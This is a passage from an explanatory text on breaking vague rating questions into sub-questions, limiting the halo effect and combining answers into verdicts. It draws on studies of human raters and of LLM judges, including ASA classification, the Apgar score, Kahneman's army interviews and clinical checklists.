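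A Texas hospital had much better results with examples based on its own staff's disagreements. *Improving agreement of ASA physical status class* (Abouleish, Vinta and colleagues, 2020) compared the class each patient received at a clinic before surgery with the class an anaesthetist assigned on the day of surgery. When staff had only the definitions, the two classes matched for 74 per cent of adults and 63 per cent of children. The researchers then read the records of the patients whose classes differed. In about a tenth of these cases, new information had arrived between the two ratings. In the rest, the researchers looked for the conditions that the two raters had judged differently.

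The Society's examples covered only 9 of the 19 most common causes of disagreement about adults. They also conflicted for some patients, since they put "mild lung disease" in class II and COPD, a chronic lung disease that can be mild, in class III. The hospital added more examples, such as home oxygen use for class III, then trained its staff and posted the list at their desks. Three years after the first measurement, the classes matched for 91 per cent of adults and 84 per cent of children. Weighted kappa, which treats a difference of one class as less serious than a difference of two, rose from 0.62 to 0.85.

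The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes could have contributed, and it cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the training. Still, the contrast with the national records suggests that it helps to take examples from cases a project's own raters dispute, and to train raters to use them. The hospital wrote no example for advanced age or for several mild illnesses together, because its anaesthetists could not agree on the class. Someone has to decide how to classify such cases before an example can help raters classify them alike.

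### Yes or no, or something in between

Many sub-questions have cases that fall between yes and no. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer strong evidence against giving raters a middle answer. The benchmark uses 2,593 human-written criteria across 101 tasks to test AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Nine human experts and three LLM judges rated 303 reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

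Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between judges and people with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. For a category such as "satisfied", F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the judge's "satisfied" verdicts that the person shares, and recall R is the share of the person's "satisfied" verdicts that the judge shares. Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three categories and 0.72 to 0.76 with two, an average gain of 18.5 points, which they report as about 20. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad.

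But Sharma and colleagues produced the two-level verdicts by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", not by asking anyone a yes-or-no question. The judges and experts understood the criteria no better than before, so the whole gain comes from how the verdicts were counted.

Much of it follows simply from having fewer categories. Suppose a judge guesses at random but uses each category as often as the person does. For a category that the person uses with frequency p, precision and recall are both p, and so is F1. The frequencies add up to 1, so macro F1 for pure guessing is 1/3 with three categories and 1/2 with two. Correcting the averages for chance in the same way as kappa gives

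three categories: (0.545 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.32

two categories: (0.730 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) ≈ 0.46.

If the corrected figure had stayed at 0.32, macro F1 with two categories would have been 0.50 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.66. By this rough calculation, about 11 of the 18.5 points come from the higher chance level. The other 7 or so come from merging two categories, so that a person who chose "partially satisfied" and a judge that chose "not satisfied" now count as agreeing.

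Partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. On the two-level scale, the three AI systems' scores fell from 67.7, 66.4 and 56.6 per cent to 61.5, 59.7 and 48.7 per cent. Roughly 12 to 16 per cent of the available points must have depended on partial verdicts, since these had earned half the points and now earned none. The systems stayed in the same order, so dropping the middle category matters little for ranking them, but it matters more to the writer of a single report who wants to know what to fix.

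A designer can often keep this information without a vague middle category by splitting the question. Suppose a criterion requires a report to give a medicine's price, dose and main side effect. Raters may disagree about whether two out of three is "partial", but three yes-or-no questions record exactly what is missing. A graded scale makes more sense when the property has no natural parts and each level has its own anchor. Extra levels don't help if raters can't tell them apart. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 2 because an earlier study found that an LLM judge's ten-point scores separated only three levels of quality.

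### More detail can change the question

Sharma and colleagues also tested shorter and longer wordings of their criteria. Many of the criteria included a few human-written examples in brackets. The judge's macro F1 was 1 to 4 points higher with these examples than without them.

They then had a language model expand each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words. They told it to keep the original content, clarify vague terms, and add examples and any missing information. Macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points. With two categories, it fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

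Sharma and colleagues suggest that the expansion shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria, which is plausible given the instruction to add whatever seemed missing. If the original criterion is "mentions side effects", an expanded one might also ask how common they are and whether alcohol makes them worse. A report that mentions only nausea passes the first version and may fail the second. The long expanded criteria also break the rule about asking one thing. The result is therefore a reason not to let a model add requirements that nobody has checked, but it isn't evidence that definitions do harm.

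### Rewriting "Is this answer helpful?"

Suppose raters have to judge a chatbot's answers to customers of a railway, and have the railway's rules to hand. The designer could replace "Is this answer helpful?" with these five sub-questions:

| Sub-question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the answer supply everything the customer asked for? | Yes / No |
| 2. Does it keep to every limit the customer set, such as a number of words? | Yes / No / Customer set none |
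| 3. Does any statement in it contradict the railway's rules? | Yes / No / Cannot tell from the rules |
| 4. Does it name a step the customer can take next? | Yes / No / Customer wanted only information |
| 5. **Hardest to answer:** Does it leave out a fact that would change what the customer should do? | Yes (name the fact) / No / Cannot tell |

A customer whose train arrived 70 minutes late asks a chatbot to explain, in under 100 words, how to claim a refund. The chatbot correctly explains in 80 words how to claim on the railway's website. Raters should have little trouble with the first four questions. The fourth resembles the criterion about helping a developer act, which Porbeck and colleagues' participants found the easiest of the four criteria they used.

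The fifth question is harder because raters have to think of something that isn't there and guess what the customer already knows. One rater may notice that the answer omits the 28-day deadline for claims. Another may think the customer needs a reminder to keep the ticket, and a third may think of nothing. In *ResearchRubrics*, most of the mismatches between judges and people involved criteria about points that a well-informed reader would expect without asking. This was partly because there were so many of these criteria.

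An expert on the rules could make the fifth question easier by listing the essential facts before anyone sees an answer. Raters would then only have to check whether the answer gives each listed fact, such as the 28-day deadline, and they would nearly always agree. But they would all overlook any essential fact missing from the list.

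## Keeping the answers separate and combining them

By the time a rater has answered four questions about a railway chatbot's reply, they have usually formed an opinion of it. If the reply is friendly and clear, they may look less hard for a missing deadline when they reach the fifth question. The five answers then partly repeat one overall impression. Psychologists call this the halo effect. A bad impression likewise makes raters judge the separate parts more harshly.

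Splitting a question reduces bias less if the rater's overall impression can still influence the answers to the parts. The designer also has to decide how to combine those answers into a verdict, and two reasonable rules can give opposite results.

### Thorndike's officers

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He studied how army officers rated their men and found that the officers tended "to think of the person in general as rather good or rather inferior". This general feeling influenced their ratings of particular qualities.

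*Procedures in Employment Psychology*, a 1926 manual by Bingham and Freyd, reports some of Thorndike's figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.51 with those for physique. Eight judges also rated the cadets' general ability as officers and their ability to fly. The average correlation between these two ratings was 0.67, even though flying is a very specialised skill.

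A correlation between two ratings does not always come from rater error, since intelligent cadets may really make better leaders. The correlation between intelligence and physique is more suspicious, because there is little reason to expect clever cadets to be so much fitter. But correlations alone cannot show how much of the link comes from the rater and how much from the cadets. A better test is to have people rate the same things with the questions together and with the questions apart.

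### Rating the criteria together or apart

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, ran such a test on Lancers, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected 50 restaurant reviews and 36 job-application profiles from workers there. Other workers then rated these texts from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Each task covered either one criterion or all five.

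Each worker's ratings of a text were closer together when the worker gave them all at once rather than separately, though the average rating was almost the same. The table shows how much the ratings varied across the criteria.

| | Variance, one criterion per task | Variance, all five together |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews** | 0.538 | 0.338 |
| **Profiles** | 0.558 | 0.404 |

The variance was 37 per cent lower for reviews and 28 per cent lower for profiles. For example, a worker who would have given a review 2 for style and 5 for coherence in separate tasks might give it 3 and 4 in a joint task.

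The halo effect probably explains part of this difference, but day-to-day changes in workers' strictness may also contribute. The single-criterion tasks appeared on different days, and a worker who is stricter on Tuesday than on Monday will give more varied ratings even without any halo effect in the joint task. Ito and Kashima also did not assign workers to the two versions at random, and many workers did both. They had no independent measure of the texts' quality, so they could not show that the separate ratings were more accurate.

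There is better evidence on accuracy for LLM judges, and it gives little support for asking about each criterion separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on nine sets of essays, answers and dialogues, 1,021 items in total, that people had already rated. Each judge assessed every item twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request that still required a verdict on every criterion.

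Three judges and nine sets gave 27 comparisons of accuracy. In 16 of them the two methods came within 5 percentage points of each other, allowing for sampling error, and in 7 the data could not settle the matter. The other 4 showed a clear difference:

| Material | Judge | More accurate method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | Gemini | Whole rubric | 6.1 points |
| Essays by language learners | Luna | Whole rubric | 5.9 points |
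| Long answers to questions | Luna | One criterion at a time | 5.3 points |
| Replies by AI assistants | Gemini | One criterion at a time | 4.5 points |

With 27 comparisons, one or two will look clear by chance. After Rao and Callison-Burch corrected for this, only the two essay results remained clear in their main test. In a second test, Luna's result for long answers also remained clear.

Asking the questions separately changed the judges' verdicts. Some verdicts changed even when a judge received an identical request twice, but more changed when the method was switched. The difference was about 10 per cent of verdicts for Luna and DeepSeek, and 3.5 per cent for Gemini.

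These changes may have failed to improve accuracy partly because the human ratings themselves contain a halo effect. In the set of assistant replies, people's scores for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. Some of that correlation is real, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. But if the rest is a halo effect, a judge that kept the two qualities separate would seem less accurate than one that mixed them up as people do. The experiment therefore gives a designer little reason to expect better scores from separate requests, but it doesn't show that LLM judges are free of the halo effect.

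### Why the shared error does not average out

If a single impression of the case skews all the answers, averaging them does not remove the error, just as it does not remove a rater's consistent bias.

Suppose that each of a rater's answers about a case contains an error with a variance of 1.0. Of this, 0.3 comes from an error that all the rater's answers about that case share, such as the effect of a good first impression. The other 0.7 is independent from one answer to the next. When the designer averages k answers, the independent errors partly cancel out and the shared one stays as it was, so

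error variance of the average = 0.3 + 0.7 / k.

With five answers, the variance is 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44. If all the errors were independent, it would be 1.0 / 5 = 0.20. The five answers are therefore worth only 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3, independent ones. Adding questions soon stops helping, because the variance can never fall below 0.3.

Bringing in other raters helps more, as long as their impressions are independent of each other:

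| Who answers | Answers per case | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, five questions | 5 | 0.3 + 0.7 / 5 = 0.44 |
| One rater, ten questions | 10 | 0.3 + 0.7 / 10 = 0.37 |
| Five raters, one question each | 5 | (0.3 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.20 |
| Five raters, all five questions each | 25 | 0.3 / 5 + 0.7 / 25 ≈ 0.09 |

Giving five raters one question each produces less than half the error variance of giving one rater all five, with the same number of answers. The advantage shrinks if the raters form the same impression, for example because all five admire a report's elegant layout.

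### Ways to keep the answers apart

A rater can work in separate passes, answering the first question for every case in the batch before starting on the second. By the time they return to a case, they may have forgotten what they thought of it, especially if the batch is large and the order changes with each pass. However, they have to reread every file for each question. Ito and Kashima paid 2 cents for a rating on one criterion and 5 cents for all five together, so five separate ratings of a text cost twice as much as a joint one.

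For an LLM judge, a separate pass means a separate request. Asking about one criterion at a time took Rao and Callison-Burch 4.9 times as many requests, but it cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. Much of the cost of an LLM judge comes from the text it generates to reach each verdict, and it generates that text for every criterion either way.

Giving each question to a different person prevents one person's impression from affecting all the answers. It also lets an electrician judge the wiring and a plumber the pipes. But more people have to learn the definitions and read the files. And if only Anna answers the safety question, and she is strict, every case will look unsafe, and nobody can tell whether the cases are unsafe or Anna is too strict. Rotating the questions among the raters from case to case, so that each rater answers every question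 for some of the cases, makes it possible to check.

**Hidden identity.** Removing names, photographs and earlier ratings from the file takes away some of what creates an impression. In Landy and Sigall's *Beauty Is Talent* (1974), 60 male students rated essays on a scale from 1 to 9. A well-written essay scored 6.7 on average with a photograph of an attractive woman, 6.6 without a photograph and 5.9 with a photograph of an unattractive woman. The difference in scores between the two photographs was larger for a badly written essay.

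Removing identifying details from files takes time, and raters can sometimes still guess whose work they are judging. For example, a rater of AI answers may recognise a model by its style. Hiding information can also remove evidence that a question needs, such as the dates that show how long an applicant held a job. It also doesn't stop raters from being influenced by features of the work itself, such as neat handwriting or a confident tone.

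If raters have already answered all the questions together, researchers can use a statistical model to try to estimate each rater's general impression of each case and allow for it. Ito and Kashima built such a model and tested it on joint ratings from ten workers. They compared its estimates with the average of about 100 separate ratings on each criterion. For the restaurant reviews, allowing for impressions raised the correlation between estimated quality and this average from 0.31 to 0.54. For the profiles, it made almost no difference (0.74 without and 0.72 with). This correction takes little effort to try, but it is too unreliable to replace careful collection of ratings.

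Whether separate passes or extra raters are worth the money depends on the questions. A rater's overall impression has little room to affect the answer to "Did hot water run from the kitchen tap?", so a rater can answer a page of such questions in one sitting. It has much more room to affect the answer to "Does the answer leave out a fact that would change what the customer should do?" A designer with a limited budget could ask the concrete questions together and keep separate passes or extra raters for the few that call for judgement. Bingham and Freyd made a related point in their 1926 manual, that the average rater will not overcome the halo effect unless the scale itself helps.

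### Ten criteria and two plans

The combination rule determines what overall judgement the answers produce. Suppose a hotel is choosing between two fire plans, and an inspector checks each against ten criteria. The one critical criterion is that guests must be able to open every exit from the inside without a key. Plan A passes the other nine but keeps one exit locked at night. Plan B passes seven, including the critical one, but fails on staff training, signs and record-keeping.

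| Combination rule | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion counts one | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | A |
| The critical criterion counts five, the others one | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 | B |
| A plan must pass the critical criterion | Rejected | 7 of 10 | B |

The inspector's answers are the same in every row, so only the rule for combining them changes the result. With nine ordinary criteria, plan A scores 9 regardless of the critical criterion's weight, and plan B scores 6 plus that weight. The plans tie when the weight is 3, and plan B wins when it is higher.

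The designer should therefore fix the rule, like the criteria, before anyone sees the plans.

### Equal weights

Adding up the answers with equal weights looks crude, but it often works well. Robyn Dawes made the case for it in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compares several ways of predicting an outcome from a handful of facts. One example concerns students' grades in graduate school. These are the correlations between the predictions and the grades the students actually got:

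| Method of prediction | Correlation with grades |
|---|---|
| People's own judgement, on average | 0.33 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to the data, tested on new students | 0.57 |
| Weights fitted to the data, tested on the same students | 0.69 |

Fitted weights look best when an analyst tests them on the students used to calculate them, because they also fit chance patterns in that sample. On new students, they did slightly worse than equal weights, which aren't calculated from a sample. People did worst, although they had the same facts.

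Equal weights do not always predict better than fitted weights. In another of Dawes's examples, which used personality test results to distinguish neurosis from psychosis, equal weights had a correlation of 0.34, while fitted weights had one of 0.46, even on new cases. That study had several hundred patients, enough to estimate the weights fairly well. Equal weighting also relies on people to choose relevant facts, know whether each one should raise or lower the score, and put them on the same scale. If one item runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, adding them gives nearly all the weight to the second.

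Equal weights still give more influence to parts that are split into more sub-questions. If four of the hotel's ten criteria concerned signs, signs would make up 40 per cent of the score, even if nobody had meant them to matter that much. To avoid this, a designer may want to average the answers within each part before averaging across parts.

The rule also has to cover answers other than yes and no. A small hotel without a lift might get six passes, one fail and three answers of "does not apply". The hotel scores 6 out of 7 if the rule leaves those three out, and 6 out of 10 if it counts them as fails. Leaving them out is usually fairer. "Cannot tell" is different because the hotel may fail that question, so it is better to get the missing information than to guess.

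### The Apgar score

The Apgar score, which the American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar introduced in the early 1950s, is probably the best-known simple sum in medicine. A doctor, nurse or midwife gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, instead of asking whether the baby is in good condition. They do this one minute after birth and usually again at five minutes.

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
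|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart rate** | None | Below 100 beats a minute | 100 or more |
| **Breathing** | None | Slow or irregular | Good, with crying |
| **Muscle tone** | Limp | Some bending of the limbs | Active movement |
| **Response to stimulation** | None | Grimace | Cry, cough or sneeze |
| **Colour** | Blue or pale | Pink body, blue hands and feet | Pink all over |

A baby with a heart rate of 120, irregular breathing, some bending of the limbs, a grimace and blue hands and feet scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. Staff can work this out in seconds, and the form makes them look at all five signs.

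Some anchors are more precise than others. Heart rate has a numerical cut-off, while "some bending" and "pink" depend on the observer, and colour is harder to judge in babies with darker skin. In *Interobserver Variability of the 5-Minute Apgar Score* (2006), O'Donnell and colleagues had staff score newborns from video recordings and found that observers often gave the same baby different scores. In a later study of colour alone, staff who watched the same recordings disagreed about when, or even whether, a baby had turned pink. Inconsistent observations limit how consistent the total score can be.

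A total also doesn't show which signs are weak. Two babies can both score 6 when one is breathing poorly and the other is breathing well but limp, and they may need different help. Staff therefore don't wait for the score before starting resuscitation. The total is more useful for recording a baby's condition and comparing groups of babies.

### Weights and serious failures

If some parts clearly matter more, a designer can give them more weight. The weights can come from the purpose of the rating and from asking what trade-offs people would accept. For example, if the hotel's locked exit counts as five minor faults, a plan whose only fault is a locked exit is rated as good as one with open exits and five minor faults. A designer who finds that absurd would need to choose a larger weight or make open exits compulsory.

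Fitting the weights to data requires an outcome to predict. A railway, for example, could find out which chatbot replies led to a successful refund claim and calculate how much each sub-question helped to predict this. Often no such outcome exists, and the designer fits the weights to raters' overall verdicts instead. The weights then reproduce what those raters valued. If they liked long answers, any sub-question that long answers tend to pass will get a high weight, which brings back the bias that decomposition was meant to remove.

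If any serious failure decides the verdict, as in HUD's rule for severely inadequate homes, good answers elsewhere cannot make up for it. This kind of rule suits cases where a single defect can do serious harm, but it is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose an inspector wrongly records a failure on 5 per cent of the criteria that a plan meets. A faultless plan that must pass all ten criteria will then pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the time, compared with 95 per cent if only one criterion is compulsory. It is therefore sensible to keep the list of compulsory criteria short and have a second person check any failure on them. Passes are also worth a second check, because an inspector can miss a real failure such as a locked exit.

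Designers can combine these rules. The hotel could reject any plan that fails on exits, then rank the remaining plans by the number of criteria they pass.

### Leaving the overall judgement until last

A fixed rule can only use the answers on the form. A rater may have noticed something important that no question covers, which is a reason to ask for an overall judgement as well. But if the rater gives the overall judgement first, it can influence every answer that follows. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came across this problem in the Israeli army in the 1950s and describes it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

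Army interviewers talked to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and then predicted how well he would do as a soldier. Their predictions were almost useless. Kahneman designed a new interview around six traits, including responsibility and sociability. For each trait, interviewers asked factual questions about the recruit's life, such as how many jobs he had held and how often he saw his friends. To limit the halo effect, they had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next. They were told not to worry about the recruit's overall prospects.

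The interviewers complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish the six scores, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and add an overall score from 1 to 5. Several months later, the army compared the scores of several hundred recruits with their commanders' evaluations. The sum of the six scores predicted the evaluations much better than the old interviews had, though still far from perfectly. To Kahneman's surprise, the overall score did just as well as the sum. The army then gave the overall score as much weight as the six traits combined.

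This suggests that an intuitive judgement is worth having once the rater has gone through the parts. But the new interview introduced factual questions, separate scores and a delayed overall judgement all at once, and any of these could have caused the improvement. To show that the delay itself mattered, the army would have needed a group of interviewers who used the same questions but gave their overall score first.

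Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony later adapted the idea for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Their mediating assessments protocol works roughly as follows, for example when a board is considering whether to buy another company:

1. Before studying the deal, the board lists the assessments that the decision depends on, such as the strength of the target's finances and the quality of its managers.
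2. Analysts make each assessment from the facts, as independently of the others as possible. Different people can work on different assessments.
3. The board goes through the assessments one at a time. It discusses whether to buy the company only after finishing them all, and its members can then use their intuition.

Because the board doesn't have to follow a formula, the protocol is easier to accept than a fixed rule when no two cases are alike. The argument for the protocol relies mostly on research into job interviews, not on experiments comparing boards that used it with boards that did not. Extending that research to large business decisions seems sensible, but how much the protocol improves them is uncertain.

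### A final verdict from an LLM judge

An LLM judge can also give its overall verdict last. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, using requests that staff and internal applications at the company T-Tech had sent to language models. Another model wrote a checklist of criteria for each request. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, decided which of two answers to the same request was better. The researchers used kappa to measure how well its choices agreed with those of human experts under each of four methods.

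| Method | Writing new content | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Overall verdict, with the checklist as guidance | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Pass or fail on each criterion, then a fixed rule | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Pass or fail on each criterion, then an overall verdict | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Under the fixed rule, an answer that failed any objective criterion lost immediately. The subjective criteria decided between the two answers only if both had met every objective criterion.

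For new content, going through the criteria before giving a verdict raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.79. For summaries, the same method did slightly worse than asking for a verdict straight away, and the judge did best when it had the checklist but didn't have to grade each item. In both tasks, a final verdict worked better than the fixed rule, which fits Kahneman's experience that a judgement made after the separate scores can add something.

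The fixed rule probably did not cause the problem with summaries. Human annotators had also marked each criterion and then given an overall verdict. When Tsymboi and colleagues applied the rule to the annotators' marks, it reproduced the human consensus with a kappa of 0.85 for summaries and 0.87 for new content. This suggests that the judge marked the criteria for summaries differently from the annotators. However, the same annotators supplied both the marks and the verdicts, so a halo effect could have inflated the agreement between them.

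Dropping the subjective criteria reduced the match to 0.72 for summaries and 0.49 for new content, so a designer who keeps only easily checked questions can lose much of what people care about.

The judge graded all the criteria in a single request, so the experiment tests whether using criteria and a final verdict helps, not whether keeping the answers separate does. Tsymboi and colleagues also picked the best method for each kind of task after seeing the results, so the advantage may be smaller on new requests.

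An overall verdict can also help improve the list of criteria. The designer records it next to the fixed rule's result and looks at the cases where they differ. If an inspector rejects a fire plan that passed all ten criteria, and explains that guests would gather where the fire engines need to park, the form needs an eleventh criterion. If the inspector can't give a reason, the verdict may reflect only an impression, and the designer has grounds to prefer the rule.

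## Tests with human raters: parts against a single overall rating

A fair test of decomposition changes only whether raters answer one question or several, whereas Kahneman's army interview changed other things at the same time. Researchers randomly assign raters to two groups, which rate the same items with the same training and the same amount of time. One group answers the vague judgement question, while the other answers sub-questions, and a rule turns those answers into a verdict on the same scale.

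Training both groups equally is hard because a list of sub-questions also teaches raters what the vague word means. Raters who answer ten questions about a lecture's structure, examples and pace know more about what the researchers mean by "good" than raters who see only "Is this a good lecture?" To separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of splitting the question, researchers would have to show the second group the ten questions but still ask for a single rating. The experiment at T-Tech did this with an LLM judge, but studies with people often omit this step.

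A fair test also needs an outside standard, such as a measured quantity or a later outcome, because raters can agree more without being more accurate.

### Estimates with known answers

The easiest outside standard is a number that someone can look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students to estimate up to five such numbers, including how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half of the students, chosen at random, estimated each number directly, while the others estimated its parts. For tobacco, the parts were the population, the share of people who used each kind of tobacco, how much they used a day, how much of each kind made up a pound, and the share of the crop exported. Simple arithmetic then combined the parts into an estimate. The people who broke the questions into parts did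 not know the true values.

Armstrong and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and if the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5. The students took part in three groups of about 50, under slightly different conditions. Each cell below gives the median error for direct estimates, then for estimates made in parts.

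| Quantity | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | not asked | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.4 / 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.3 / 2.2 | 5.4 / 2.3 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Polaroid colour films used | 21.1 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 7.0 | 5.1 / 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 103.2 / 2.1 | 18.0 / 7.4 | 9.0 / 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | not asked | 831.3 / 147.8 | 351.0 / 184.7 |

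Estimates made in parts were significantly more accurate in 9 of the 13 comparisons and slightly less accurate in one. They also had fewer very large errors. Across the three groups, 64 per cent of the direct estimates for tobacco were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of the estimates made in parts. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each median comes from only about 25 students and the direct estimates for tobacco varied widely between groups.

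Parts probably helped because the students had some idea how many people smoked but none of what a national tobacco crop weighs. But errors in the parts also multiply. If they are independent, the variance of the logarithm of the answer is the sum of the variances for the parts:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ².

Suppose an answer is the product of four parts, and a typical estimate of each part is wrong by a factor of 2. A typical answer will then be wrong by a factor of 2^√4 = 4. That is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than the direct guesses for the number of families, which were wrong by a factor of 1.3.

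Later work fits this reasoning. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two published studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not for six others. They then ran experiments with 280 people and ten problems, and decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain values.

For estimates, arithmetic determines how to combine the parts. For example, the number of families equals the population divided by the average family size. No such rule connects peeling paint and shared bathrooms to the adequacy of a home, so the designer of a rating has to choose one. The students also had no vague word to interpret. Their results are good evidence that breaking a question into parts can make up for poor knowledge of the whole, but they don't show whether it stops raters from using different definitions.

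### Lectures on videotape

Jako and Murphy (1990), in *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement*, had raters judge the quality of videotaped lectures at three levels of detail, from broad judgements to simpler, narrower ones. Breaking the judgements into parts increased both the agreement between raters and the accuracy of their ratings.

Jako and Murphy also tried replacing ordinary rating scales with estimates of frequency. For example, instead of rating how clearly a lecturer explains things, a rater might estimate how often the explanations were clear and how often they were confusing. This improved neither agreement nor accuracy. Perhaps raters who have not kept a tally base their estimates on their general impression, so the estimate adds little to an ordinary rating. A designer who wants counts may need to have raters count while they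 watch.

This experiment is closer to a designer's problem than the tobacco experiment, but its outside standard is weaker because nobody can look up the true quality of a lecture. Researchers in such studies usually measure accuracy by comparing raters with experts who have studied the tapes carefully. If the experts are too easily impressed by confident speakers, a rater with the same weakness will look accurate. The raters also all watch the same tapes, while managers who assess their staff once a year have each seen different things and forgotten many of them, so the benefit may not carry over to annual appraisals.

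### Grading a term's work

Teachers in Sweden often have to turn a term's work into a single grade. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of doing this. All read the same 16 texts, four by each of four 12-year-olds learning English. One group received the texts in four batches over a semester, graded each text, and then gave each pupil an overall grade. The other group received all the texts at once and gave only the overall grades.

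| Agreement on the overall grade | Each text graded first | Overall grade only |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 66% | 46% |
| Same grade or one step apart | 94% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The first method, which Jönsson and Balan call analytic, splits up the pupil's work but not the quality the teachers were judging. "What grade does this text deserve?" is still a vague judgement question. The teachers put the pupils in nearly the same order with either method and gave similar reasons for their grades. They seem to have disagreed mainly about where one grade ends and the next begins, or about how much each criterion should count.

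The first group also had an advantage. The final session took 90 to 120 minutes in both groups, but teachers in the first group had already read and graded every text. A second reading might have made their grades more consistent even if they hadn't graded each text the first time. The reported p < 0.001 for the difference in rank correlation also makes the result look more certain than it is. Jönsson and Balan tested differences between pairs of teachers, so one unusual teacher affects every pair that includes them, and the study had only 24 teachers and four pupils.

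A larger experiment, *Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021), randomly assigned 74 teachers of English or mathematics to the same two methods and found a similar pattern. Teachers who graded each assignment before giving an overall grade agreed more with each other on the overall grade in both subjects, though the effect was weaker in mathematics and statistically significant only in English.

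This time the two groups explained their grades differently. Teachers who saw everything at once referred more often to the grading criteria, while those who had graded each assignment often cited grade levels without naming any criteria. Some of them may simply have averaged their earlier grades. An average of four grades varies less than a single impression, which would explain the better agreement, but averaging doesn't bring the final grade any closer to the official criteria. Neither experiment had an outside standard for judging which grades were more accurate.

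### Checklists and examiners' impressions

Medical schools have compared scoring the parts of a performance with making broader judgements for decades. In a clinical skills examination, a candidate might examine an actor playing a patient or stitch a wound on a model while an examiner watches. With a checklist, the examiner records whether the candidate performed particular actions, such as washing their hands. With a global rating scale, the examiner judges the whole performance or gives broad impressions of a few aspects of it.

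Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, found 45 studies that used both kinds of form in simulated tasks, about half of them in surgery. They pooled the reliability figures:

| Consistency (95% interval) | Checklists | Global rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.85) | 0.78 (0.71 to 0.83) |
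| Between items on the form | 0.66 (0 to 0.84) | 0.92 (0.84 to 0.95) |
| Between stations of an examination | 0.69 (0.56 to 0.77) | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.85) |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or overall ratings. Checklists produced better agreement, and distinguished better between trainees, than earlier work had suggested. Scores on the two forms had a pooled correlation of 0.76, and the evidence on how each related to other measures was usually similar.

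The higher consistency between items on global scales may not be an advantage, since the halo effect can also produce it. Consistency across stations is more interesting because candidates face a different task at each one, so a score that stays consistent probably reflects general skill as well as familiarity with one procedure. Global scales seem somewhat more consistent across stations, although the intervals overlap.

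A checklist can miss skill because it gives credit for each action, whether or not the action was worth taking. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the examiner has a checklist of 20 questions and tests. An experienced doctor hears that the pain feels like tearing and spreads to the back, suspects a torn aorta, compares the pulses in both arms and orders an urgent scan. A student works through most of the list, including diet and family history, but doesn't notice that the tearing pain is urgent. The student scores 17 and the doctor scores 8, though an expert examiner would probably prefer the doctor.

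A designer could give the scan more weight or add a time limit for ordering it. But the list would then have to allow for every good shortcut, and each new task needs its own list. An expert with a global scale can recognise a shortcut that nobody foresaw, and can use the same scale for many tasks, but the school has to have an expert. Ilgen and colleagues point out that checklists are fairly easy to use even for raters who don't know the clinical task well, and that the steps give examiners specific feedback for the candidate.

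The review mostly compares many narrow questions with a few broad ones, rather than with a single rating, because many global scales have several items. For expert examiners, it gives little reason to expect the narrow questions to be more reliable.

### Risk of bias in medical trials

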